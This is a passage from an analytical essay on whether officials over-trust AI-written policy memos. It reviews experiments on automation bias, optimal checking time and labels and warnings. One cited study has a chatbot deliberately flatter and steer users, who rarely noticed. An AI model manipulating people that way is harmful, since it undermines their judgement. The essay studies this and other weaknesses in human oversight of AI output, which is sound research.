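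People can also rely too much on a system because their organisation tells them to. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of the Patriot missile system. In 2003, failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's judgement. A department that ordered its officials to accept a tool's legal summaries would have the same problem, even if none of the officials was biased towards automation.

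### The same memo under an expert's name

One way to test a reviewer for automation bias is to imagine giving her the same memo attributed to a respected human expert. If she would accept it from the expert too, accepting it from a model is not automation bias, although the memo may still mislead her.

Her approval could have several other explanations, all of which would also apply to the expert's version. She may find the comparison with aviation convincing (persuasion). She may have expected the licensing unit to need 40 staff, but settle on 20 after reading that 15 are enough (anchoring, the pull of a figure people see before working out their own). Or she may accept the memo mainly because she already favours licensing (selective adherence).

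Hiding a model's involvement in a memo might make an official more careful if she approves the memo because a model wrote it, but it would change nothing if she would trust a human expert just as much.

Many researchers leave out the human comparison. They count how often people follow a machine's wrong advice and call the result automation bias. The count is useful, but even people who use imperfect advice sensibly will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who cannot check it would be right 70 per cent of the time on her own. She does best by always following the tool, even though she will then follow all its wrong advice.

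### Teachers and police officers

In an experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes the experiment as a first test of whether front-line public decision-makers are prone to automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of that bias.

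They found none in a second experiment either, but this time they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions made by an algorithm and by an expert. The participants were therefore selective in the advice they followed, and a bad prediction from a person could do about as much harm as one from an algorithm.

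Selten and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021 with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would normally prefer. For the robbery, this was the place near the motorway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars.

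The officers completed 294 scenarios. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at about 5.3 for recommendations that matched normal police judgement and about 4.9 for those that went against it. The more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Some recommendations came with a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust.

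Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers don't blindly trust AI but follow it when it confirms what they already think. This is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. Officers' trust in recommendations that contradicted their judgment was still above the middle of the scale. The experiment could not show whether they trusted the system too much, because neither the recommended location nor the alternative was known to be correct. No officer received the same recommendation from a human colleague for comparison.

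It can also be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with you. Suppose that an official and a tool are each right 70 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, and that their errors are unrelated. The tool is then right about 84 per cent of the time when it agrees with the official (0.49 / 0.58) and 50 per cent of the time when it disagrees, so he should trust it more when they agree.

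An official who follows a tool only when it agrees with him makes a mistake if his own view is unreliable, as with a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic group, or if the tool is much more accurate than he is. If he were right 70 per cent of the time and the tool 90 per cent, the tool would be right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements. He would stay at 70 per cent if he ignored it in those cases. A minister who reads AI-written memos this way will rarely be persuaded to drop a bad idea and will easily accept a wrong memo that suits her.

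### Friendly and hostile aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify it from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

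The participants were members of the public. They changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human who had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training. When the adviser was supposedly still in testing, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human.

People's likelihood of changing their answer after AI advice also varied with their knowledge of AI. The estimated probability was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners that fades with experience. On that reading, an official who has just taken an introductory course on AI might be at more risk than a colleague who has never used it. But changing an answer was often the right thing to do, so these figures do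 not show who relied on the AI too much.

They argued that the public was a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would actually identify aircraft. With Samotin, they later tested this by giving the same task to people much closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey.

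The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These shares include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and skill at the task. The public was therefore a poor substitute for the cadets, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that uses the public to learn about officials.

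Kahn and colleagues think training probably explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The public also did the task three years before the cadets, when ChatGPT was not yet widely known.

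The difference between how often people changed their answers for an AI and for a human analyst was not statistically significant among either cadets or the young public. Cadets did so only about 7 per cent more often for the AI. Testing had a larger effect on cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The comparison between AI and human advisers therefore showed no clear automation bias among cadets. However, the experiment had only about 1,000 cadet trials with each kind of adviser, so it could easily have missed a true relative difference of 20 per cent.

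### Medical questions with an AI-written analysis

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested written analyses, which are closer to a policy memo than advice that says only "friendly" or "hostile". They recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam, then read an analysis by one of eight language models, including GPT-5.1 and some much weaker ones, and could change their answers.

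Across 939 judgements, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. The table shows how often participants corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one, depending on whether the model's answer was right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who were wrong and changed to the right answer | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Participants who were right and changed to a wrong answer | 5.6% | 10.3% |

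The 10.3 per cent figure matters most for reviewers because it measures how often people with relevant training gave up correct answers after reading a mistaken analysis. It is not a precise estimate, since the published rates imply that it is based on only about 15 cases. Participants also abandoned 5.6 per cent of their correct answers when the model was right, so some of the changes made after a mistaken analysis probably had little to do with the model's mistake.

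On average, these participants relied on the models too little. The models were right in 65.0 per cent of the trials, while participants scored 57.5 per cent. Participants would therefore have done better by copying the model every time, though they could not have known this in advance. If automation bias means giving a machine more weight than its accuracy warrants, participants on average showed the opposite, even though some were misled.

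Participants who changed their answers also explained why. In 58.9 per cent of the coded explanations, they said in some form that they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. This is the study's best evidence that the source itself influenced participants. However, they gave their explanations after seeing the correct answers, which may have affected what they remembered. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether a doctor's written opinion would have produced the same deference.

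Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the harmful changes to wording. In one of their examples, a patient has earwax but reports hearing well. A participant who had answered correctly changed their answer because of the AI's statement that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". The researchers think this wording made a possible loss too prominent. They may be right, but the sentence also contains a medical claim that the participant had not considered, which could have changed the answer however it was phrased. The same difficulty arises with the sample memo's line about attackers breaking into power and water networks.

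The human results show that reading a model's analysis helped people on balance but led a minority to make mistakes. They cannot show that style misled anyone, because the researchers did not give people the same information in different words. The researchers did hold the information fixed in another part of the work, but the decision-makers there were language models simulating people.

### Distrust of algorithms

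People can also reject automated advice that they would do better to take, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Their own figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. But the comparison seems to count cadets as having "rejected" advice when they were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and about four in nine of these should have come with AI advice, which makes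 roughly 524 trials. The comparison covers 516. It would cover about half as many if it included only trials in which the AI disagreed with the cadet's first answer.

The researchers warn that people may keep their answers because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the system. The cadet study is weak evidence that officials distrust algorithms. The clinical study is better evidence that people underuse good advice. When the model had the right answer, participants who had started with a wrong one switched to it only 36.4 per cent of the time. Some of those who didn't switch may have distrusted AI, while others may have been attached to their first answer.

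Distrust would not necessarily protect a department from bad memos. Suppose that one AI-written memo in five is seriously wrong, and a suspicious minister who can't tell which ones are wrong rejects half of them. Out of 100 memos, she would reject ten bad ones and 40 good ones on average, and one in five of those she approved would still be wrong. She would do better only if her distrust led her to look for the errors.

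Some officials in an office can defer too little to automated advice while others defer too much. A lawyer may dismiss a model's correct warning about section 14 because he dislikes the tool, while a finance official accepts its count of four firms without checking it. Their average level of deference could look sensible and hide both problems.

### From quick judgements to memos

These experiments cast doubt on the general claim that officials defer to automated advice, but most of them differ from memo review in ways that could hide automation bias. The aircraft spotters and the medical participants gave their own answers before they saw the advice. A reviewer usually reads the recommendation first. She may never estimate for herself how many firms train large models or how many staff a licensing unit needs, and would then have no answer of her own to compare with the memo's.

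The experiments also provide almost no evidence about errors of omission, such as overlooking the duty to notify because the model did not mention it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. The officers and the teachers' assessors were also responding to advice they had been given.

Another difference is how much experience people have with the system. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, such as aviation. The officers in their study encountered a mock system at most three times. An official who has read 200 sound drafts from the same model may treat the next one differently, partly because people tend to check a system less as it proves reliable.

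*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research that linked complex tasks and time pressure to overreliance on automated advice, and found that having to answer to others reduces it. In many departments, the same memo will reach both a special adviser, who faces complexity and time pressure with 40 submissions to read, and an official who has more reason to be careful because she must put her name to a legal opinion.

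Deference to a model may also be confused with deference to a colleague. An official may accept a model's draft because he trusts the model, then edit it and send it to a minister under his own name. The minister may accept it because she trusts him. Only the official has shown automation bias, but any error he missed still reaches the minister, and an experiment that tested only ministers would not detect his bias.

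No published experiment seems to have had officials review AI-written governance memos that contain known errors. The cadets were the participants most like officials, but their task was to identify aircraft. The medical participants worked with the text most like a policy memo, though they used it to answer exam questions and nobody checked their qualifications. None of these experiments had civil servants working with a language model.

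The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take memos like the one on licensing, insert known lookup and reasoning errors, and give them to officials who review such memos for a living. Half the officials would believe a model had written the memo, and half would believe an experienced colleague had. If both groups missed the same errors, the memos would have misled them without any automation bias. If the first group missed more, the premise that officials defer to automated advice would have its first direct support. If it missed fewer, officials would be warier of machines than that premise implies.

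The experiment would need more people than most of the earlier ones had. Suppose officials catch 60 per cent of the errors in a colleague's memos and 50 per cent of those in a model's. If each official reviewed one memo containing one error, researchers would need about 390 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Selten and colleagues had 124 officers in total.

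## Why reviewers check less as the work seems better

The argument's sixth premise is that review effort (the time reviewers spend on a document and the number of checks they make) falls as the work seems better. Cutting back can be reasonable, since checking one memo takes time away from other papers, and an official who has read 200 sound drafts from one model has some reason to spend less time on the next. The premise supports the argument only if reviewers cut back by more than the quality of the drafts justifies.

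### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right.

He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or recommendations that were always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on the first 12 résumés, the first four without AI, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. The results below come from the other 32 résumés and are adjusted for differences between the groups.

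| | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| AI always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each résumé. The worse AI made recruiters more careful, and they spent about ten seconds longer than any other group. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI didn't make them hastier than usual.

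The paper's best-known result, that people decide better with a worse AI, is much less secure. When decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the one-point gap between the groups using the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. On that scale, the group with the worse AI led by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

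The published averages also give a rough estimate of how often recruiters accepted bad advice. Out of 100 résumés, the better AI was wrong on about 15, and recruiters accepted about seven of those mistakes. The worse AI was wrong on about 25, and recruiters accepted only one or two. Recruiters with the better AI still relied on it too little overall, because they also rejected about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. They would have scored 85 per cent by copying it every time.

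Dell'Acqua had used a simple model to predict that a better AI could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and estimates the probability that the candidate is good. She can decide on that basis alone, or make an effort that lowers her payoff by *C* and always gives the right answer. She makes the effort only when her estimate lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If the AI is useless, she has nothing to go on, so she always makes the effort and is always right. She is also always right if the AI is perfect, though she never makes the effort. With any AI in between, the signal is sometimes wrong but strong enough that she doesn't make the effort. As the AI improves, her accuracy therefore falls from 100 per cent and then climbs back.

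The left side of the U exists only because Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort gives perfect accuracy. In the experiment, recruiters working without AI were right 72 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that effort gives 80 per cent accuracy, and that a recruiter makes the effort only if it raises her accuracy by more than ten percentage points. She will stop looking whenever the AI is at least 70 per cent likely to be right. This lowers her accuracy when the AI is between 70 and 80 per cent likely to be right, and raises it when the AI is more reliable than that. Whether a better AI does harm then depends on how often each case arises. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming perfect accuracy is unrealistic, and expects a J instead of a U without it. Careful reviewers of policy memos are also far from perfect, so his model is a poor reason to think that better drafts will lead to worse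 decisions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) is the closest later test, though not a direct replication. In it, people online judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. They made less effort when the AI was confident, but the resulting loss did not outweigh the benefit of better information. In those cases they were also less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Both experiments support the premise that people put in less effort when the AI seems better, but neither gives much support to the idea that departments should want worse AI.

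### The best time to stop checking

We can't tell whether a reviewer has cut back too far without knowing how long she should check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives an answer from the search theory B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose that a draft has a serious error with probability *q*, and never more than one. If the error is there, the reviewer's chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

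1 − e^(−V/κ),

where *κ* (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find. If *κ* is an hour, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding the error in one hour, 86 per cent in two and 95 per cent in three. An error that she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

After *V* minutes, the chance that the memo contains an error she hasn't found is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with probability 1/κ and saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

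q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1.

She should stop when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo calls q†. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If *q* is already below q†, she should not check at all.

Suppose a serious error in a policy memo takes an hour to find on average and an hour to repair, and causes a loss equivalent to 6,000 minutes (100 hours) if the reviewer misses it. Then q† is 60/5,940, or about 1.0 per cent. In the earlier example of misplaced trust in polish, the reviewer believed that 9.7 per cent of polished memos contained a serious error, but 29.4 per cent did.

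| | Believes 29.4% (correct) | Believes 9.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 202 minutes | 136 minutes |
| Memos that go out wrong | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The trusting reviewer looks more efficient but loses about 55 minutes per memo overall. She saves about 68 minutes at first, including about a minute on repairs, but the additional errors she misses take up about 123 minutes later. A reviewer who believed the error rate was three times its true value would waste less time, about 26 minutes per memo.

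In the model, a reviewer with correct beliefs keeps checking until the chance of an undiscovered error is 1.0 per cent, whatever the initial error rate, *q*. If better drafting cut *q* from 29.4 to 2.9 per cent, she should check for 64 minutes instead of 202. She would save time without being misled, but just as many wrong memos would go out as before. That number would fall only once *q* dropped below 1.0 per cent, when she should stop checking altogether.

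This exact result depends on the detection curve, the formula for finding errors. In Lijo's simulations with other curves, the share of errors that escaped changed as drafts improved. If the reviewer stops as soon as she finds an error, slightly more errors escape as drafts get better. But for any detection curve, believing that errors are rarer never makes it optimal to check for longer.

### Errors that more time does not find

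In the model, a patient reviewer will eventually find any error. That assumption is reasonable for the invented study in the sample licensing memo, but not for the missing duty to notify, which a reviewer might not think of even after a week. If she can find at most 60 per cent of serious errors and the true error rate is 29.4 per cent, about 12 per cent of memos will stay wrong however long she looks.

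The remaining errors escape because the reviewer stops checking at some point. In total, nearly 13 per cent of memos go out wrong if she has correct beliefs and stops at the best time, and nearly 15 per cent do if she trusts polish. Misplaced trust does harm, but most of the wrong memos would have gone out anyway, and persuading her to check for longer would prevent few of them.

Some reviewers also have far less time than they should spend according to the model. A special adviser with 15 minutes for each submission would have a 22 per cent chance of finding a serious error, even if every error could be found. About 23 per cent of the memos would still be wrong after his review. He would use all 15 minutes whether he believed the error rate was 10 or 29 per cent, so polish would not change how long he checked, though it could still affect which parts he looked at.

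### An AI reviewer told the wrong error rate

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. One version of Claude checked short briefs that another had drafted, each with nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo put a wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. At those rates, checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error.

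In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 briefs (30 per cent) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it missed none of them. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed the errors in nine of the 12. Under the time values set in the instructions, the lighter checking saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135.

The reviewer missed these errors only because it did not look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3 per cent figure was unverified but then checked nothing.

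The experiment tested an AI reviewer, not people. The stated error rate of 3 per cent was false, but under the instructions it made not checking the right choice, so the AI reasoned correctly from a wrong number. A human reviewer of memos has no price list and may not have a definite error rate in mind. The briefs also contained only lookup errors, which nine lookups were certain to expose. Even on this task the AI did not follow the formula closely, since it nearly always checked either every figure or none.

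### What people do with work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short computer programs. The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks missed. When they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of cases.

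Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required check, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five other cases a participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't notice. Similarly, a reviewer who opens two of a memo's footnotes has done some checking but hasn't tested whether aviation is a good model for AI.

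In interviews with 12 other people, one said of using a system that had worked well for a while, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous program had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defective one. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so this is weak evidence at best. If it holds for memos, a reviewer who catches an invented study may check the next memo carefully but relax again by the one after.

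Anthropic (2026), the company behind Claude, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use by analysing 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an app. Users gave more instructions in those conversations than in the rest, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

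Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it needs no further questions. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or that people may check the result elsewhere. An official might well take an AI-written memo to a colleague instead of questioning the chatbot. The data are observational and cannot separate these explanations. They also compare finished products with ordinary answers, so they don't show whether people check good drafts less than bad ones.

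People may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer, even when they are still looking. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images often miss rare items. Lijo's model leaves this effect out, because in the model the chance of finding an existing error depends only on the time spent reviewing. If the effect also occurs in memo review, it will cancel part of the gain from better drafting, even if reviewers spend as long on each memo as before. Nobody seems to have measured it there, and reading an argument is very different from scanning an image.

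### More drafts for each reviewer

Reviewers may also check less because they have more to read. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers submit each change as a "pull request" for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

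The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it was in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that reviewers approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

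This looks more like overload from work of every kind than misplaced trust in AI work that looked good. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval.

Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes as human review declined, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Some of the missing review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well enough. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses slower harm, such as code becoming hard to maintain. The equivalent in government would be counting the decisions ministers reverse within weeks, which would be a poor measure of whether the decisions were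 right.

Other studies of software provide similar but incomplete evidence. Code reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported having more work to review, and about 61 per cent called careless AI-written submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the accepted changes people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time, for changes with and without traceable AI use. It interprets this as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention, but the rate could also have fallen because changes became longer.

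A policy department could face the same problem. If officials can draft three times as many memos and the minister has the same number of advisers, each memo will get a third of the time unless advisers ignore some of them. An adviser who used to spend 15 minutes on a submission would have five. If finding an error takes an hour on average, Lijo's formula implies that his chance of catching one that is there would fall from 22 to 8 per cent, however suspicious he was of the drafts. Submissions also need the minister's attention, which may limit how many a department sends up, but there is no similar limit on the internal papers behind them.

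### When checking less is justified

A reviewer is right to check less if drafts have improved and she judges their quality accurately. Lijo's drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 2.1 per cent. Checking became worthwhile only at 4.5 per cent, so someone could reasonably have skipped the review on that task. Agarwal and colleagues similarly estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol had replaced the older model in their fact-checking experiment, adding people would have barely improved accuracy. Both tasks have known answers, so researchers could count the errors.

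She is also right to spend less time on a memo that would do little harm if it were wrong, or on a part that someone more competent will check. The special adviser doesn't need to look up section 14 if he knows that a lawyer will. Australia's employment department relied on Deloitte's quality assurance, which Deloitte later admitted had failed.

Reviewers aren't justified in checking less if only the appearance of the drafts has changed, as in the worked example, where the model polishes every memo without correcting any. A run of good memos on familiar subjects is also a poor reason to check less on an unfamiliar one, since the error rate for a new licensing regime may differ from the rate for routine grant renewals.

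A reviewer who knows exactly how often drafts are wrong can still check too little if other people bear the consequences of the errors. Suppose she knows the true rate is 29.4 per cent but counts only a tenth of the loss from a missed error, 600 minutes instead of 6,000, because the rest will fall on other departments or her successor. For her, the best checking time is 58 minutes, and 11 per cent of memos go out wrong. This effect is much larger than that of misplaced trust alone. If she also believes that only 9.7 per cent of memos are wrong, her best choice by her own estimates is not to check at all, and every error gets through.

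### Why reviewers rarely learn the error rate

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment knew how accurate their AI was and had eight practice résumés on which to test it. Reviewers of policy memos have no practice memos and are not told the AI's error rate, which their department probably does not know either. That rate depends on the subject, the model, what the official asked for, and how well the official checked the result before passing it on.

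Light checking can strengthen a reviewer's belief that light checking is enough. Suppose she believes that 9.7 per cent of memos are wrong, when the true rate is three times that. If she checked each memo for 136 minutes, she would find errors in about 26 per cent of them and soon realise that her belief was too low. At 15 minutes a memo, she would find errors in only about 6.5 per cent, and might conclude that the drafts were even better than she had thought. With these figures, she will find fewer errors than she expected if she spends less than about 24 minutes on each memo.

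Errors of reasoning make this worse because a reviewer may never find them, however slowly she reads. If she catches every invented source but never notices when a draft omits an option, she will learn from experience how often drafts contain invented sources, but not how often they omit options.

Events after the decision will also rarely correct the reviewer. A court may strike down an order that section 14 did not allow, but nobody will see how a duty to notify would have worked instead of licensing. The department may also have changed models several times by the time anyone evaluates the policy.

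The remaining way to learn the error rate is to audit drafts thoroughly and count the serious errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below a given threshold, a department must find no serious errors in a sample of roughly three divided by that threshold. For the 1.0 per cent threshold in the worked example, that is nearly 300 memos. The memos would have to be of the same kind and come from the same drafting process, and the auditors would have to be able to recognise a bad inference or a missing option. A large department might manage this for routine correspondence, but in a decade it may not write 300 memos advising on whether to license AI training.

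## Review procedures that expose errors a reader would miss

A department that cannot measure its error rate can still change how its reviewers work. Changes could range from labeling a draft as model-written to having a second analyst answer the question from scratch. Researchers have tested several such procedures, but on tasks involving meals, mazes, quiz questions and X-ray searches rather than policy memos.

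### Labels and warnings

The easiest step is to tell the reviewer that a model wrote the memo. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether this makes people harder to persuade. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o on one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

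The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's support changed or how accurate they thought the message was. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so a suspicious reader had none to find. They also labeled the model an expert. The experiment therefore does not show whether a plainer label would make reviewers check a faulty memo more carefully.

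Programmers say they check AI work differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review code. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and 44 per cent would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19 per cent for a human one. But experiments that the paper summarises give mixed results. In one, 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code, and labelling the author as a person or an AI had no detectable effect. In another, with 28 participants, those who knew a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

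Labels are still useful for deciding which memos should go through a more demanding review. This only works if officials admit to using a model, and some use one without permission.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning, which gives readers more information than a label. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds about a political topic. Some first read a few sentences saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced their attitude change by about 48 per cent, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Adding which way the model would argue made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

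A warning that halves an argument's persuasive effect helps only when the argument is wrong. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If a warning had halved the effect of Claude's arguments, people would have been right about 76 per cent of the time instead of 82 when Claude argued for the right answer, and 63 per cent instead of 55 when it argued for the wrong one. If a minister responded in the same way, and four of every five memos she received were right, she would be right about 74 per cent of the time instead of 77. She would accept fewer bad memos but reject more good ones. With these figures, the warning would improve her decisions only if fewer than about 55 per cent of the memos were right.

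Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people notice and check AI errors, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail did better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A department that keeps a list of the errors it has caught could write such a description for its reviewers, telling them, for instance, if its model often quotes a section of an Act without the definitions.

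Recognising manipulation and resisting it also seem to be separate abilities. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. When it flattered or agreed with them, they noticed 4 per cent of the time and followed its suggestion 77 per cent of the time. The researchers briefed some participants beforehand and alerted others during the conversation. Requiring a written response to the briefing or alert did not significantly reduce how often people complied. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

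### Deciding before reading

A reviewer can also work out her own answer before she opens the memo. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick judgement and makes someone think. Medicine and aviation have long used such devices, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). One example is a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

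In the best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

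| Identified the right ingredient | All questions | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The delays and extra steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have lost about as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice. The three versions of the delays and steps did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people pause, but it only indirectly supports making them decide before seeing the AI's advice.

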